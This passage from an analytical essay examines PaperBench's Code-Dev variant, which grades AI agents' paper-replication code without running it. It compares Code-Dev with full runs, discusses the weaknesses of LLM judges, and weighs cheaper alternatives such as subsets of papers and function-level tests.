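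| Gemini 2.0 Flash, could stop early | 5.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |

Across these nine rows, the correlation between the code development score and the full score is about 0.99, and ranking by full score would swap only the last two rows. The line overestimates the weakest agents' scores by four or five points but is close for the strongest.

This agreement is partly due to the agents being weak. They earned almost nothing for execution or matching results, so nearly all of each full score came from code development. As agents get better at running experiments, more of the difference between them will come from requirements that Code-Dev ignores. This had already begun with o1, whose small gain from a longer time limit came entirely from execution and matching results, so Code-Dev would have missed it. Estimates of full scores for the agents of late 2026 should use a new line fitted to those agents'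 results.

### Code that looks right and fails

Suppose an agent is replicating a paper on image classification. One of its files loads the images and stores each label as a decimal number, such as 3.0. Another file computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, using a library function that accepts these labels only as whole numbers. A judge checking each file separately finds the right images and labels in the first and the right formula in the second. The model and the evaluation code look fine too. But when someone runs the program, it stops with an error on the first batch and produces no results.

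This attempt would keep its credit for code development in PaperBench and probably lose the rest, but it could score close to 100% in Code-Dev. An agent that ran the program would see the error immediately and could fix it by changing one line.

Faults like this do occur in code that otherwise looks good. Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, tested PaperCoder, a system that writes a code repository from a paper. When they ran its code for five papers, they had to change an average of 0.81% of the lines to make it work. Typical fixes were replacing an outdated library call or correcting a data type mismatch.

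Some faults are harder to find because they produce no error message. In another check on five PaperCoder repositories, four reproduced at least some of the published results, and the fifth failed because its loss function was badly designed. People make such mistakes too. In the LayerNorm Scaling repository, the authors' method was never switched on, but training ran normally and any judge could read the method's code. Only a comparison of results with and without the method would show that something was wrong.

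PaperBench's judge can easily miss a mismatch between two files. It grades each requirement separately, and it reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant when a submission is too long to read in full. It is also least reliable on code development requirements, which are the only ones that count toward a Code-Dev score.

The errors may also be systematic. *AutoReproduce* (2025), which presents another system for replicating papers, warns that model judges may overrate how well code matches a paper. Papers describe methods in general terms, so code that does roughly the right thing can seem to fit the description. If the judge is given the official code for comparison, the agent may lose credit for not guessing settings that are in that code but not in the paper.

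Seo and colleagues found that a judge's scores can depend heavily on its reference material. They had a model score repositories from 1 to 5, using only the paper as a guide. PaperCoder's code for 30 ICML papers averaged 4.73 and the authors' own code 4.80, a difference small enough to be chance, although the authors' repositories were more than twice as long across all the papers in the benchmark. When the model was also given the official code, PaperCoder's average for the ICML papers fell to 3.72. Some of that drop may be unfair to PaperCoder, for the reason that *AutoReproduce* gives.

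### How paper-to-code systems use Code-Dev

Code-Dev suits systems like PaperCoder because their main output is code. PaperCoder plans the files and the order to write them in, works out what each file must do, and then writes them one at a time. It doesn't run anything along the way. On Code-Dev, it scored 45.1% with o3-mini and 51.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better of OpenAI's two agent setups scored 16.4% and 35.4% with the same models.

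This comparison somewhat favors PaperCoder. Seo and colleagues' scores for OpenAI's agents are identical to the code development scores from OpenAI's full runs. Those agents attempted the whole task, so they had reason to spend some of their 12 hours installing software and running experiments, while PaperCoder could work only on the part that Code-Dev grades.

PaperCoder keeps its lead when the code has to run. Seo and colleagues tested it on ten PaperBench papers with the full rubric, using a model to debug any code that crashed. PaperCoder scored 28.5%, compared with 11.2% for the better of OpenAI's setups. This is stronger evidence of PaperCoder's advantage than the Code-Dev result. The ten papers may be easier or harder than the full set, so the drop from 45.1% on Code-Dev to 28.5% doesn't measure exactly how much execution matters.

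Seo and colleagues asked authors to rank different systems' implementations of their own papers, and 22 of 25 put PaperCoder's first. Of these authors and other annotators, 92% thought that the top PaperCoder repository would make replication easier than starting from scratch. Code-Dev is a reasonable test when a person will take over the draft and get it running.

A benchmark that gives no credit for execution also changes how developers set up their systems. *AutoReproduce* normally includes a debugging phase that tests the code on small samples of data. This phase made the code more likely to run and brought its performance closer to that of the official code. For Code-Dev, the developers switched it off and had the system write code for all of the experiments instead. The system scored 44.1% with o3-mini, even without its step for studying related papers. Switching off debugging makes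 sense for Code-Dev, but researchers would not want to use the version that earned this score.

Another system, in *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025), extracts hundreds of yes-or-no criteria from a paper and uses them to check and revise its code. This is a sensible way to find missing pieces, but it closely resembles how Code-Dev grades, so the system may improve its Code-Dev score more than its ability to get experiments to work. The researchers report the share of requirements passed as well as the usual weighted score, which helps readers see whether the weights are driving a result. The two measures can differ a lot. Pooling all 3,674 code development requirements would give the paper on forgotten examples 24% of the total, whereas each paper counts for 5% of the normal Code-Dev average.

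Comparisons with people need particular care. *DeepCode* (2025) uses Code-Dev to compare its system with commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and with the best of three human attempts on a subset of papers. In OpenAI's study, people's best attempts on three papers earned 72.4% for code development but 41.4% overall. A system that scores above 72.4% on Code-Dev has beaten people at the part of replication they did best, but its score doesn't show whether it would also beat them at running the experiments or matching the results. *DeepCode* describes Code-Dev as a test of whether models can independently reproduce leading research. This is too strong, because Code-Dev never checks results.

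Researchers sometimes cut Code-Dev down further. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a smaller official set of Code-Dev papers and stops its baseline agents after one hour. It justifies the time limit by citing OpenAI's results, which levelled off early. But OpenAI observed this with o1 on four papers, and another model might keep improving for longer. Scores based on fewer papers, less time and no execution are useful for comparing versions of one system under the same conditions, but they are weak evidence of how well it replicates papers.

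### Cheaper tests that still run the code

The table compares Code-Dev with two other ways to save money. It uses Starace and colleagues' 2025 prices for one o1 attempt per paper and excludes GPU costs.

| Version | Papers | Does anyone run the code? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PaperBench | 20 | Yes | $9,320 |
| Full PaperBench with a shortened rubric | 20 | Yes | About $8,130 |
| Full PaperBench on half the papers | 10 | Yes | $4,660 |
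| Code-Dev | 20 | No | $4,200 |

Testing ten papers in full costs only slightly more than testing 20 with Code-Dev. OpenAI took the first approach in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a report on the tests and safeguards for a coding model released in December 2025. OpenAI used ten PaperBench papers that each need less than 10 GB of external data and turned off web browsing, which prevents agents from looking up the official code.

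Cutting the number of papers from 20 to ten raises the standard error of the average score from about 2.4 points to 3.4, if scores vary between papers as much as o1's did. This error matters less when comparing two agents on the same ten papers, because both face the same easy and hard ones.

Choosing the ten papers by limiting data size makes the benchmark easier to run, but it may remove papers that use large collections of images, and handling large datasets is part of the work. OpenAI used a similar rule for a smaller version of MLE-bench, its benchmark of data science competitions. It chose 30 of the most interesting and diverse competitions from those that need less than 50 GB and less than ten hours. Picking papers at random within each topic would represent the full benchmark better, but a builder might have to pay for some very large downloads. Either way, a score on ten papers isn't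 comparable with one on all 20.

Using a small subset of papers doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep running the benchmark. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) don't include PaperBench among the tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI relied instead on MLE-bench and on tasks from its own code and experiments.

Starace and colleagues also tried to make grading cheaper while still running the code. They merged all the requirements below a certain level of the rubric into larger items, each of which the judge scored from 0 to 1. On one submission, merging everything below the third level cut the cost of grading tenfold, to less than Code-Dev's $10 per paper, and the score stayed close to the original. But their tests were preliminary, and merging worked badly in some cases. It would also save little overall, because the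 agent's model fees are far higher than the cost of grading.

Builders can also choose smaller experiments, as RECLAIM does by setting one match target per paper. One result per paper from running the code is better evidence of whether agents can obtain published results than hundreds of judgements about code that nobody has run. Code-Dev covers more of each paper, so it better measures how much of the paper an agent can implement.

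An even cheaper addition to Code-Dev would be to run each program for a few training steps on a tiny sample of data, much as *AutoReproduce* does when debugging. This would catch the crash in the image classification example and often wouldn't need a GPU. It would usually miss a badly designed loss function, because a program with that flaw can run without errors and still train the model to do the wrong thing.

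### Testing one function at a time

Builders who only want to know whether a model can turn a described method into code can test single functions. They give the model the paper and a working repository with one function removed, then run the model's replacement on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with those of the original function. A program can grade the results, so builders don't have to pay for a model judge.

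One PaperBench requirement is to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A test could check that a rescaled reward of 0.5 goes in bin 16 and one of 0.99 in bin 31. A function that put equal numbers of rewards in each bin would usually fail. The builder could also test a rescaled reward of exactly 1, using the original function's output to decide whether 32 is an acceptable answer. Such a test takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, while a judge reading the code has to work out each case without running it and may overlook the reward of exactly 1.

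Good tests for one function can still miss problems in how several functions work together. Kim and colleagues address this in AutoExperiment by running the whole experiment after the agent has replaced the missing functions. That takes more compute than testing each function separately, but it checks that the new code works with the rest of the program.

Function-level tests also need working official code and a fixed name and set of inputs for each function. This means the builder has already made many of the decisions that an agent faces in a replication task, such as how to divide the program into files and which data to load. Code-Dev leaves those decisions to the agent. It can grade any code layout and also works for papers with no public code. A developer who wants quick, repeatable feedback on how well a model implements equations would do better with function-level tests. A developer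 improving how an agent plans a whole repository would learn more from Code-Dev, and could occasionally run the full benchmark on a few papers to check that better code also produces better results.
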